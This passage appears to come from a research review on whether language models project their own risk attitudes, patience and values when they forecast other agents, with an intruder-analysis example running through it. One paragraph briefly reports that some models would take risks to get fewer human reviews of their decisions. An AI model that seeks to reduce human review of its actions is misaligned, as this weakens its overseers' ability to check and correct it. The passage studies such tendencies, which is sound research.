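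Abels and colleagues also used the ranked probability score, which accounts for how far a forecast is from the truth when the options have a natural order. It would suit an escalation ladder like Payne's.

The simplest baseline is to always answer 50%. Other baselines assume that the target will gamble as often as before, repeat its choice from the most similar past question, maximise expected value, or do whatever the model itself would do. The most demanding baseline is an ordinary statistical fit to the same past choices. It shows how much anyone could learn from those choices, which may be very little if there are only three of them.

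Before testing a real model, the experimenter should also simulate forecasters that follow each view and check that the analysis can identify them. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* did this for rival accounts of how people learn, generating data from each account 200 times and confirming that the analysis always identified the account that had produced the data. Wilson and Collins (2019) give a beginner's introduction to such modelling, with code, in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*.

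### What each view predicts

Suppose a language model, Model A, has a default r of 0.6 and forecasts the choices of three targets. The numbers in the table are invented. Each target's switching point is the sure amount it finds as good as a 50% chance of 100.

| Target's true r | True switching point | r implied by Model A's forecasts | Switching point Model A expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 56.1 | 0.2 | 42.0 |
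| 0.2 | 42.0 | 0.4 | 31.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.9 |

Model A puts the targets in the right order but makes them too similar. Its forecasts fit a straight line with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.3:

implied r = 0.3 + 0.5 × true r

Errors of this size could mislead the analyst whose intruder must choose between files worth 40 and a 50% chance of a database worth 100. An intruder with r = 0.2 and β = 0.2 would try for the database about 60% of the time, but Model A would predict about 15%. Model A would still correctly predict the more likely choice for the other two targets, so a test with only this question could easily miss the pattern.

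The line is consistent with Model A giving its own risk attitude half the weight in each forecast. Its own r is 0.6, so averaging that with each target's r would add 0.3, which matches the intercept. But Model A may instead be using an estimate that typical agents have an r of 0.6, and averaging each target's r with that estimate. Its forecasts would then be the same even if its own r were quite different.

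The next step is to give the same task to Model B, whose default r is 0. The table shows the line each explanation predicts for each model.

| Explanation | Model A (own r = 0.6) | Model B (own r = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection at half weight | 0.3 + 0.5 × true r | 0.5 × true r |
| Fixed belief that typical agents have r = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.5 × true r | 0.3 + 0.5 × true r |
| Rational-agent assumption at half weight | 0.5 × true r | 0.5 × true r |
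| Accurate picture | true r | true r |

Data from Model B can distinguish projection from the fixed belief, because projection predicts an intercept of 0 and the fixed belief predicts 0.3. But they can't distinguish projection from the rational-agent assumption. Model B's own choices maximise expected value, so its r is 0, the same as a rational agent's. Both explanations therefore predict the same forecast for every target, and more data from Model B would not help. Distinguishing these two errors requires a model whose own choices depart from expected value, as Model A's do.

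The targets should include both risk-seekers and risk-avoiders. *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others’ Preferences Under Risk* reports that people tend to see both groups as closer to risk-neutral than they are. If all the targets were cautious, a forecaster that shifted its predictions towards neutrality would look the same as one that predicted that everyone would be bold.

### Finding models that are not risk-neutral

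Many leading models of 2026 resemble Model B on small gambles but show risk attitudes at higher stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral on a gamble worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the expected value for certainty on one that paid either $5 million or $15 million, an r of about 0.6. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 10% on the small gamble and 24% on the large one, so its r rose from about 0.75 to 1.9.

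GPT-5.6 could therefore serve as both Model A and Model B. The r it attributes to a target should rise with the stakes if it projects its own risk preferences, but not if it assumes a rational agent. However, people also become more cautious as stakes rise, as Mikaelson and colleagues point out, and the model may have learned this, so it could attribute a rising r without projecting. Showing it past choices, at both low and high stakes, by targets whose r stays the same at every scale would reduce this problem.

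Comparisons between different models are hard to interpret because the models may also differ in their beliefs about typical agents. It is better to compare the same model before and after a change to its own attitude. Experimenters can make this change by retraining the model, as Buchanan and Foster did with Llama, or by altering its internal activity while it runs. Retraining might also change the model's beliefs about others, so the experimenter should check that its estimates of typical agents have not changed.

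### A regression from research on people

Economists have already measured projection across many people predicting an AI's choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) report a January 2025 experiment in which 300 Americans made choices in nine economic problems, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose, on average, when it acted for a human user in the same problems. Participants earned a bonus for predictions within 10% of the right answer.

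For each problem, the researchers fitted the line

P = α + ρX + error

where P is a person's prediction about GPT-4o, X is how far that person's own choice lay from the group's average, and ρ is the degree of self-projection. In one problem, participants could stake any part of 200 tokens on an even chance of getting back 2.5 times the stake. The slope was 0.44, so someone who staked 50 tokens more than another participant typically predicted that GPT-4o would stake 22 more. GPT-4o's choice, of course, did not depend on who was predicting it.

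In September 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choice of other people instead.

| Problem | Slope when predicting GPT-4o | Slope when predicting people |
|---|---|---|
| Stake part of 100 tokens at 35% odds | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Stake part of 200 tokens at even odds | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Name a price for waiting 30 more days | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Give away part of 100 tokens | 0.35 | 0.55 |
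| Guess two-thirds of the average | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Participants might have just remembered their own answers and repeated them. To check, He and colleagues included a prediction about giving away part of 200 tokens, a choice that participants had never made themselves. Participants' generosity in the four related problems explained between 10% and 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their choices about risk explained less than 4%. Participants therefore seem to have projected a trait, generosity, and not just repeated remembered answers.

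The researchers also corrected for careless answers, which push the slope towards zero. Someone who stakes 150 tokens on a whim, for example, reveals little about their attitude to risk. The correction used each person's choice in one risk problem as a second measurement of the attitude behind their choice in the other. It raised the slopes for predicting GPT-4o from 0.37 to 0.49 and from 0.44 to 0.50.

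A wrong average prediction doesn't by itself show self-projection. In the problem with 35% odds, participants staked 32 tokens on average and predicted that GPT-4o would stake 36, but it staked only 12. They could have made that error by treating GPT-4o as a typical person, much as Model A might rely on a belief about a typical agent. Only comparing forecasters with one another can show whether each one is also using their own attitude.

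To turn the regression round, the language models become the forecasters and the simulated agents their targets. Since the targets' attitudes are now known, they can go into the equation too:

implied r = α + ρ × (model's own r) + τ × (target's true r) + error

In the invented example, projection at half weight gives ρ = 0.5, τ = 0.5 and α = 0. The fixed belief gives ρ = 0, τ = 0.5 and α = 0.3. The rational-agent assumption gives ρ = 0, τ = 0.5 and α = 0. An accurate picture gives ρ = 0, τ = 1 and α = 0.

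One advantage of testing language models instead of people is that a model has no access to its earlier answers if it makes its own choices in one conversation and its forecasts in another. However, there are far fewer models than people, and models from the same company may have much in common.

Running one model many times is a poor substitute. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) fitted a risk preference to each of 100 runs of Llama-3.3-70B and to each of 764 people. The preferences had a standard deviation of 0.19 across the runs and 0.33 across the people. A narrower spread makes the slope harder to estimate. If much of the spread is due to chance, the estimated slope will also be too low, as it was for the careless answers.

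### When your own choice is good evidence

A positive ρ need not be a mistake. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this argument in 1989 against the usual reading of the false consensus effect. Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, restates it with a bag of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. One person draws a blue chip and another draws a red one, so they should give different estimates of how many chips are blue. If one draw gave them no information, neither would the next, and they would learn nothing even from 100,000 draws.

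A person's own choice is likewise a sample of one from the group they belong to. If every mix of chips is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the share of blue chips after k blue chips in n draws is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

That gives 67% to the person who drew blue and 33% to the person who drew red, a gap of 33 points. The students who agreed to wear the sandwich board and those who refused gave estimates 29 points apart, slightly less than the rule allows. Dawes also cites evidence that using one's own answer helps. Students in Oregon predicted how most Berkeley students had answered a personality questionnaire, and those who tended to assume that others agreed with them were more accurate.

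Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, accepted the arithmetic but doubted that people followed it. People who did follow it should rely less on their own choice when they have better evidence. The researchers described the sandwich-board experiment to 222 students and asked what percentage had agreed to take part. The students then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then twenty.

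Under Dawes's rule, after hearing of twenty people who agreed, someone who would have refused should estimate 91% agreement, and someone who would have agreed should estimate 96%. The gap between their estimates should shrink from 33 points to about 4. In the experiment, the gap began at about 20 points, smaller than the rule allows, and stayed roughly the same however many people had agreed.

Two other experiments in the same paper support this conclusion. In one, the bias persisted even when students were warned about it or told the right answer after each estimate. In the other, students learned how one other student had answered a question. Their own answer moved their estimates by about 21 points and the other student's by fewer than 10, although each answer was a sample of one. Dawes conceded in 1999 that giving one's own response more weight than another person's is a truly false consensus.

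Later work suggests that the overuse depends on the conditions. In *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, Vanberg formalized Dawes's argument and predicted that the effect should disappear once people learn how others behave. Engelmann and Strobel had already found this in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears* (2000), when they paid participants for accuracy and showed them what others had chosen. Their participants gave their own choices too little weight. But in *The False Consensus Effect: Deconstruction and Reconstruction of an Anomaly* (2004), Engelmann and Strobel found that the effect returned if participants had to make a small effort to retrieve the information. Krueger and Clement's students underused the information even though it was in front of them, perhaps because it was hypothetical and nobody paid them for accuracy.

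To test a language model, the experimenter should vary how many of a target's choices it sees, for example none, 3, 10 and 50. A sensible forecaster would rely less on its own attitude as it saw more choices, so ρ should fall towards zero. If ρ is still high after 50 choices, Dawes's argument no longer justifies the model's reliance on its own attitude. The experimenter could also present the evidence in two forms, a tally and a raw log that the model has to count itself, because an analyst's evidence about an intruder usually looks more like the log.

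The experimenter can also tell the model at the start that a computer drew each target's r at random from a stated range. The model's own choices then carry no information about the target, so it has no good reason to rely on them. A low τ could still be correct, because when a forecaster has seen only a few choices, its best guess lies between the r implied by those choices and the average of the range. The statistical fit to the same choices shows how far the forecasts should move towards that average.

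### Noise that looks like caution

A risk-neutral target that picks at random one time in five will gamble 90% of the time if every question offers a gamble worth more on average than the sure amount. All of its mistakes will be safe choices, so fitting its choices without accounting for noise would make it appear risk-averse. Adding questions where the sure amount is worth more reduces this error, because some of the mistakes will then be gambles.

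Abels and colleagues offer a fuller remedy in their paper of October 2026, which estimates preferences and noise together. They write the probability of an action a as

P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × F(a) + ω × M(a)] + ε / n

F(a) is the probability that an agent would choose a if it planned to the end of the game, and M(a) is the probability if it looked only one step ahead. The agent looks only one step ahead with probability ω. With probability ε, it ignores the values and picks at random from the n available actions. F and M both use the logit rule with precision β, plus a term for any tendency to repeat the last action. F also includes a discount factor.

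The method searches for combinations of preferences and noise that make the observed choices likely, and keeps all the plausible ones. For example, a player who contributes little to a shared fund may care little about others, heavily discount future benefits or fail to plan for them. If the data don't distinguish between these explanations, the estimate of how much the player cares about others will be appropriately uncertain.

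Repeating scenarios helps to identify the noise in a model's choices. Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They ran 100 of their 500 scenarios in each game ten times, so differences between runs with the same opening could not come from the situation. On scenarios not used for fitting, the joint method predicted choices better than a version that assumed near-perfect choice. It also did better than a version that fixed each model's preferences at those in its persona prompt and estimated only the noise.

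The same experiment shows where recovery can fail. Across whole profiles, the estimated preferences matched the instructed ones well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 depending on the game. But models instructed to give material payoffs a weight of one third had an average estimated weight of 0.47, and those instructed to give them a weight of one half averaged 0.48. Either the method could not tell these preferences apart or the models did not act on the difference. Testing the method on simulated targets, whose preferences are known exactly, would show which. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and noise jointly does not guarantee a unique division between them.

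Ge and colleagues likewise used separate parameters for risk preference and decisiveness when they compared models with people.

### Other ways to get a false result

Changes in wording can shift a model's own risk attitude enough to hide projection or be mistaken for it. Mikaelson and colleagues tested their 20-token gamble in 37 rephrased versions and 31 versions with an added sentence that should not have mattered. Even after they excluded the most variable fifth of the versions, Claude Opus 5's switching point ranged over about 0.9 tokens in each set. A fall of that size from its usual 9.1 tokens would raise r from about 0.12 to 0.22. The switching points of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed. In some of the realistic scenarios, most of the instability came from adding a sentence that told the model its goal was to maximise a quantity. Experimenters should leave out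 such sentences and use the same set of wordings for the model's own choices and its forecasts.

The experimenter should also ask every question again with the options swapped, as Buchanan and Foster did, and average the results.

Experimenters should also use the same stakes to measure a model's default choices and its forecasts of people's choices. Mikaelson and colleagues found that seven of nine models were more cautious when playing for a person's money than for their own tokens, by 0.27 tokens for Claude Sonnet 5 and up to 1.42 for Kimi K3. If experimenters measured defaults with tokens and forecasts with money, they could mistake the added caution for a belief about people.

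People's predictions also depend on how real the other person seems. Hsee and Weber (1997) found that participants expected others to take more risks than they would themselves when the other person was abstract, but not when the other person was vivid. Models may also respond differently to a bare list of choices than to a detailed portrait of a burglar, so a thorough test would use both.

A model that recognises a famous experiment may recite the published result. For example, Bose found that gpt-oss-120B conformed only after the prompt named the conformity experiment. Newly generated payoffs and unfamiliar stories make recitation harder. The experimenter can also change a well-known game so that its famous answer is wrong.

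Showing a model the target's choices may also change the model's own attitude. *Mimicry without understanding* argues that models copy choices even when those choices reveal nothing about preferences. For instance, a person who takes two dollars over one yen has not shown a liking for dollars, because two dollars is worth more. If a model adopts the target's attitude after reading its choices, their attitudes will match without any projection, so the model's default has to be measured in a separate conversation.

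In games between players, a player's choice may also match its prediction of the other player without projection, because it may choose in response to that prediction. *Isn't everyone like me?*, a study of people, does not count its cooperative players as evidence of projection, because their choice made strategic sense whatever they expected. Choices whose outcome doesn't depend on anyone else avoid this problem.

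A model may refuse to forecast what a malicious agent will do, and these refusals can bias the results. Suppose a model would predict that an intruder chooses the database in 60 out of 100 prompts and the file server in 40, but it refuses half the time when its answer would be the database. Of the 70 answers left, only 30 (43%) name the database, so the model appears to predict a cautious intruder. A model may also answer every prompt but understate the intruder's willingness to take risks. The experimenter should report refusals alongside the forecasts and test the same numbers in a harmless scenario, such as an investor choosing between two funds. If the implied r is higher for the intruder than for the investor, the change of scenario has affected the forecast.

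### Testing patience and values

For patience, the targets need known discount factors and choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The factors are often close to 1, so it is easier to compare half-lives, the time a reward takes to lose half its value. A monthly factor of 0.93 gives a half-life of just under 10 months, 0.97 gives 23 months and 0.99 gives 69.

The experimenter has to measure the implied r first, using gambles that pay out immediately. Otherwise, a model that wrongly represents an intruder as risk-averse may appear to represent the intruder as impatient, because either error can lead the model to predict that the intruder will sell access early.

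Some of the new choices should also impose a deadline, like those that led Claude and Gemini into mistakes in Payne's games. A model that represents the intruder's patience should predict that a deadline will change the intruder's behaviour, while a model that has only learned that the intruder usually waits will predict more waiting.

The rational-agent view makes a less definite prediction about patience than about risk. An agent that maximises expected value has an r of zero, but a rational agent can be patient or impatient. The experimenter therefore has to define "rational" patience in advance, for example as discounting money at a normal interest rate. Rationality does not determine what an agent wants either, so the experimenter also has to define rational values, which might mean wanting as much money as possible.

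*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a direct test for values. Models from two families held 160 negotiations over matters such as a job offer, each with five issues to settle. Each side had a private table showing how many points every issue was worth to it. The researchers then gave the transcripts to a model that had not taken part, along with a points table of its own, and asked it which issue mattered most to one of the negotiators.

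The reader saw the same transcript twice, with only its own table changed. The reader named the right issue 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's priorities and 51.6% of the time when its table reversed them. Guessing would give 20%. Because the evidence about the negotiator was identical, the 15-point difference must come from the reader's own stake. The readers' confidence would not have revealed these errors, since it averaged 0.54 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones across all the tests that asked about a negotiator's priorities.

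Li and colleagues call this egocentric projection. It is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the reader's interests directly. But those interests came from the prompt, like the choices of the student characters in Choi and colleagues' experiment, so the result does not show that a model projects its default values. The matching table also showed the reader the correct answer. Most of the difference between the two tables came from the matching one, since readers in the baseline condition were right 53.8% of the time, only slightly more often than those with the reversed table.

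A test of default values would need models whose preferences differ without instructions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 are good candidates because they differed sharply in how much they would risk for fewer human reviews of their decisions. An experimenter could have both models forecast the choices of simulated AI agents that put known weights on independence. If Opus 5 underestimated those weights and GPT-5.6 overestimated them after seeing the same choices, the result would be hard to explain with the rational-agent view. The two models might still hold different beliefs about a typical AI agent's preferences, so the experimenter would also have to ask them about those beliefs.

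## Whether models infer an opponent's traits from behaviour or only use what they are told

An analyst asking a language model about an intruder can give it a description of the intruder, the logs, or both. If the model can infer the intruder's attitude to risk from the logs, it has little need for a default. Otherwise it must base its forecast on something else, perhaps its own attitude, expected value or a belief about typical intruders. In the regression described earlier, τ measures how closely a model's estimate follows the target's true attitude. A low τ is consistent with either projection or the rational-agent assumption, so it doesn't show which one the model is using.

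The models Payne tested often forecast well, but their prompts listed the opponent's recent moves and marked which ones had matched its announcements. To find out what a model can infer for itself, researchers have to compare its performance with and without that kind of help.

### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) made this comparison in a game with two hiding places. In each of the 50 rounds in a match, a hider and a seeker choose a place at the same time. The seeker gains a point if they choose the same place and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse.

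The opponents are six computer programs. Three follow simple rules, such as repeating a choice that won and switching after a loss. The other three predict the language model's next choice and update their predictions by a fixed rule after every round. The simplest of these estimates how often the model picks each place. The second assumes that the model is estimating the program's choices in the same way, and the most advanced allows for a model that plays like either of the first two.

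Since the researchers know each program's beliefs and choice probabilities exactly, they can score three things separately:

- how many points the model wins in live play
- how accurately it forecasts the opponent's next choice
- how accurately it reports what the opponent expects it to do

They measured forecasts and belief reports mostly on recorded matches, where a model's answer could not affect what happened next. The error is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true one. A model that is always off by 10 percentage points has an error of 0.01, and one that is always off by 23 points has an error of about 0.05.

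| Model and measure | Extra information | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to forecast: error | The opponent's type and settings | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| GPT-5.4: forecast error | The opponent's true belief | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.4: agreement with the best action | The opponent's true belief | 66.7% | 96.3% |

When the prompt left out the opponent's type and settings, the trained Qwen model lost most of its forecasting skill. Always answering 50% gave an error of 0.059 on a similar set of matches. Part of the loss may have come from the unfamiliar prompt, because every training example had included those details. Xie and colleagues therefore trained the model further, leaving the details out of half the examples. The model's error on prompts without the details fell to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of extra training with the details always present.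 Forecasts improved for the two more advanced belief-tracking programs but got worse for the simplest one.

GPT-5.4 had no special training for the game. The table compares its choices when it used its own estimate of the opponent's belief with its choices when it used the true belief. Knowing the true belief makes the choice much easier, since a hider who knows that the seeker expects it on the left only has to go right. GPT-5.4's own estimates seem to have been somewhat useful, because it chose even worse when it was given beliefs taken from other matches. All of these figures come from 54 decisions in six matches, so the rise from 66.7% to 96.3% means 52 good choices instead of 36.

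Asking GPT-5.4 to report the opponent's belief along with its forecast did not reliably help. In 24 further matches, the forecast error was 0.064 without the question and 0.059 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The reported beliefs were less accurate than always answering 50%. GPT-5.4 could calculate the opponents' probabilities almost perfectly when the prompt gave the exact update rules, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. The recorded moves did contain useful evidence, because a predictor trained on other matches had an error of only 0.019 on the same histories, although GPT-5.4 had no such training.

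### Winning without understanding the opponent

A player can do well in this game with a poor forecast. Suppose the hider goes left with a probability of 90%. A seeker who estimates that probability at 55% will go left, as will one who estimates it at 90%, so both will win nine rounds in ten on average.

Xie and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose good moves. Against the most advanced belief-tracking program, its average score as seeker rose from −13.5 to 2.3 points a match. A second version, also trained to state the opponent's strategy and next move, improved its play too. But on six recorded matches its forecasts had an error of 0.131, while always answering 50% would have given 0.052. The researchers read these forecasts from the model's confidence in a one-digit answer, so overconfidence may explain part of the error.

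Winning can also depend on how easy the opponent is to exploit. After reinforcement learning, a version of the same model won about 88% of its rounds as seeker against the program that repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss. It won only about 51% against the most advanced belief-tracking program, and it lost to GPT-5.4 by an average of 8.6 points a match.

A coherent explanation is not much better evidence than a win. In one version of the model, the predicted move, the best reply to it and the final choice were consistent with one another at least 99% of the time, yet the forecasts were worse than always answering 50%. These results come from one game with two choices, and the researchers ran each training method only once, so the gap could be quite different in other games or repeat runs.

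Persuasion experiments support the same conclusion. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people and OpenAI's o3 to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader could reveal or withhold facts about the proposals, and the right facts to reveal depended on what the target already knew and cared about. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did very well if the prompt listed the target's knowledge and values, but no better than chance if it had to find them out. People did moderately well in both conditions. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) reported a similar difference for o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model.

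The program answered the persuader's questions truthfully, so at least part of o3's problem was asking the right questions and using the answers, which is a different skill from reading an intruder's logs. When human targets replaced the program, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, clearly so when it already had information about the target. Moore and colleagues suggest that it relied on rhetoric, which works on people even if the speaker has no accurate picture of them.

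### Working backwards from actions to goals

Bayesian inverse planning infers an agent's goals using the calculation described earlier for the candy experiment. It assigns a starting probability to each goal the agent might have, then raises or lowers that probability based on how likely an agent with that goal would be to take the observed action.

Suppose the intruder ignores the files and creates a hidden administrator account. With invented numbers, the update looks like this:

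| Possible goal | Probability before | Chance of creating the account | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell data quickly | 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 20% |
| Keep long-term access | 30% | 60% | 0.18 | 72% |
| Disrupt the company | 20% | 10% | 0.02 | 8% |

The products add up to 0.25, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. If the intruder takes another action, the last column becomes the new starting point. The method doesn't require the intruder to share the analyst's goals, but it covers only the goals on the list. It also depends on the third column, which an analyst or a model could easily fill in using their own idea of what a sensible intruder would do.

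In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had language models write the list of goals and estimate how likely each goal made each action. Ordinary code then applied Bayes' rule. In their first experiment, GPT-4o watched a simulated person walk through several rooms towards a Japanese restaurant that was out of sight at the start. The person saw that it was closed, turned back, passed a Mexican restaurant and ate at a Chinese one.

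The best explanation is that this person prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined method gave that explanation a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o with a plain prompt gave it 1.2%, less than the 5% it would have received if the probability had been spread evenly over the 20 explanations listed. Reasoning through the whole method in a single answer raised the figure to 11.9%. Two other prompting methods became more confident that the person liked Chinese food best, because the person ended up eating it. A model that made the same mistake about the intruder would conclude that the intruder wanted the file server, when it might have taken the files only because it couldn't reach the database.

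The method also helped on 300 questions about what a person searching an apartment was looking for. GPT-4 answered 34.0% correctly by itself and 67.5% with inverse planning. People answered 74.0% correctly. Most of the gain came from questions in which the person's beliefs had changed during the search, where GPT-4's score rose from 2.7% to 80.4%. When the person held a false belief, the score rose only from 42.7% to 46.6%. That weakness would matter in security, where an intruder may act on a false belief about what the defenders can see.

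### Learning a traveller's preferences

In the restaurant task, the model had to interpret one short series of moves. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models get better at predicting someone as they see more choices. A model recommended one of three flights to a simulated traveller and then learned which flight the traveller preferred. After five rounds, it recommended flights from new sets. The travellers differed in their preferences for departure time, duration, stops and price, which gave 624 possible types.

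Predictions made with Bayes' rule identified the right flight 81% of the time after five rounds. The eight language models, which included GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were right 37% to 58% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 47% for people. Most of the models improved little after the first round. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference, as did playing 30 rounds instead of five. In the candy experiment, GPT-4o had ranked what individual choices revealed much as people did, so combining evidence from several choices may be harder than interpreting one.

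*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that untrained models tend to fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. One would expect this sort of default from a model that cannot learn from the evidence. The default could be a fixed belief about typical travellers, but a model that itself preferred cheap flights would make the same error.

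Training can reduce the problem. Qiu and colleagues trained three small models to copy recommendations calculated with Bayes' rule, including the wrong ones from early rounds. The models' final accuracy rose from 37–38% to 68–76%. Training them on the traveller's true choices raised it only to 53–62%. Even when a recommendation based on Bayes' rule is wrong, it is a reasonable conclusion from the evidence so far, while the right answer may depend on preferences the traveller has not yet revealed.

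*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined these trained models more closely. A Gemma model trained on Bayes' rule agreed with the rule's recommendations 84% of the time, and one trained on true choices agreed with them 69% of the time. The internal activity of the model trained on true choices contained more information about the traveller than the model used in its own recommendations. A model can therefore pick up the relevant evidence and still predict badly because it does not act on that evidence.

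### Recovering preferences from offers

Negotiation is a more natural test, because each side has a reason to hide what it wants. *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on 60 simulated negotiations covering five topics. Each model read one side's offers and estimated how much that side cared about each issue and how much it liked each option. The researchers used these estimates to rank every possible deal, then compared that ranking with the negotiator's true one. They did this for both sides of each negotiation, which gave 120 tests per model.

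They also tested a simple counting rule. It gives an issue more weight each time the negotiator leaves it unchanged between offers, and it rates an option more highly the more often it appears. The table gives the correlations with the true rankings for three of the models and the counting rule.

| Topic | o4-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
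| Fruit | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Holiday | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Island | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Kuru and colleagues conclude that language models did better than the traditional rules on most topics. But on a simple average over the five topics, the counting rule ranked deals better than all eight models. Its lead comes entirely from the island topic, where the two sides' interests conflicted most. Some models were better than the counting rule at judging how much a deal was worth to the negotiator. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical error averaged about 0.17, compared with 0.24 for the counting rule.

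The prompt also included advice on interpreting the offers: early offers show what a negotiator really wants, later ones show concessions, and an issue matters less if its value changes often. This advice suited the negotiators in the study, which were programs that conceded over time. The study shows that models can apply a good rule for reading behaviour, but it doesn't show that they would have found the rule themselves. Such advice would be less useful against an opponent who behaved misleadingly on purpose.

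Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, split the task of estimating other parties' preferences between GPT-4.1 and a program. GPT-4.1 picked out statements of preference from what the parties said, and the program combined these with their offers using Bayes' rule. In the test, six parties negotiated over a sports facility, and only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all of them. When every party used this method, all six reached agreement in 62% of negotiations, compared with 32% when GPT-4.1 estimated the other parties' preferences directly and 37% when it negotiated without making explicit estimates.

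More accurate estimates cannot easily explain the whole difference, because one party's estimates of the others had an average squared error of 159 with the combined method and 163 with direct estimation. Konishi and colleagues think the combined method did better partly because it was more evenly accurate across the parties. Their method relies on people being broadly truthful about what they want, which is a poor assumption about an adversary.

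Even a good estimate of an opponent's traits may have little effect on how a model behaves. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), negotiating models often identified what their partner wanted well before the end of the talks. But the final price was only weakly related to how much each side cared about price, and strongly related to the first price proposed. GPT-5.4 made good use of its opponent's beliefs in hide-and-seek, but the best reply there was obvious, whereas in a negotiation a model still has to work out which trades to offer.

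### Building an explicit model of the opponent

In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve predictions by having a language model write down a hypothesis about how its opponent decides. The method builds a diagram called a structural causal model, in which arrows run from what the opponent can observe, through its possible beliefs, to its action. At first, every observation points straight to the action. After each round, the language model suggests beliefs that might explain what the opponent did, and the system keeps the ones that come up most often.

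To predict the next move, the model works through the diagram one step at a time and looks up similar steps from earlier predictions that were correct. In the main test, GPT-4o played a version of the two-thirds game in which the target is 80% of the average. Its opponents were also GPT-4o, reasoning step by step.

| Version of the method | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
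| With a fixed diagram | 30.4% | 19% |
| With possible beliefs added | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rarely suggested beliefs removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With examples of correct predictions | 25.3% | 61% |

About 70% of the improvement in prediction came from the fixed diagram, which contained no beliefs. Adding beliefs reduced prediction error by only 3.3 percentage points but raised the win rate from 19% to 51%. Here too, the win rate was a poor measure of how well the model predicted its opponent.

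Cao and colleagues then gave the finished diagram and examples to Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model. Its prediction error fell from 76.1% to 45.8% without any training, which again suggests that a model can use a description of an opponent that it might not have been able to produce itself. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows show patterns inferred from observed play and have not been verified as causes of the opponent's decisions. The diagram might therefore fail if the opponent's circumstances changed, as GPT-5.2's circumstances did when Payne's games had deadlines.

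The study compared this method with other ways of prompting a model, but not with a simple rule such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last guess. Such rules can be hard to beat. In *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (2026), no language model did better than a rule predicting that investors' recent activity would continue, which was right 79.8% of the time about whether they would trade on a given day. Always predicting no trade would have been right 75.2% of the time, so a model could look accurate with almost no information about the individual investor.

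### Risk tolerance and patience

The restaurant, flight and negotiation studies are about goals. The number-guessing and investor studies are about actions, and the hide-and-seek study is about both actions and beliefs. No published study appears to have tested whether a language model can infer an opponent's risk tolerance or patience from past choices, with the answer checked against a known value.

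The closest test for risk is *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), which compared models' predictions of people's lottery choices with their actual choices. The models received demographic details but no earlier choices, and they predicted that people would be more cautious than they were. For patience, *EconEvals* checks whether a model can follow an interest rate stated in the prompt, which tests only whether it can use what it is told. The negotiators in Kuru and colleagues' study conceded at different speeds, which might have revealed something like patience, but the study scored only what the negotiators wanted. The later section on security analysis covers work on inferring loss aversion from intrusion records.

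Buchanan and Foster showed with a Llama model they had retrained that choices can contain enough information to infer an attitude to risk. But their questions stated the returns and the risks, while an intruder acts on a private estimate of the odds.

An example of inverse planning shows why this matters. Suppose the intruder takes the files worth 40 and leaves the database worth 100. The analyst initially considers three explanations equally likely. The last two columns use the choice rule from the earlier test, with β = 0.2.

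| Possible intruder | Chance of taking the files | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk (r = 0), expects a 50% chance of success | 12% | 6% |
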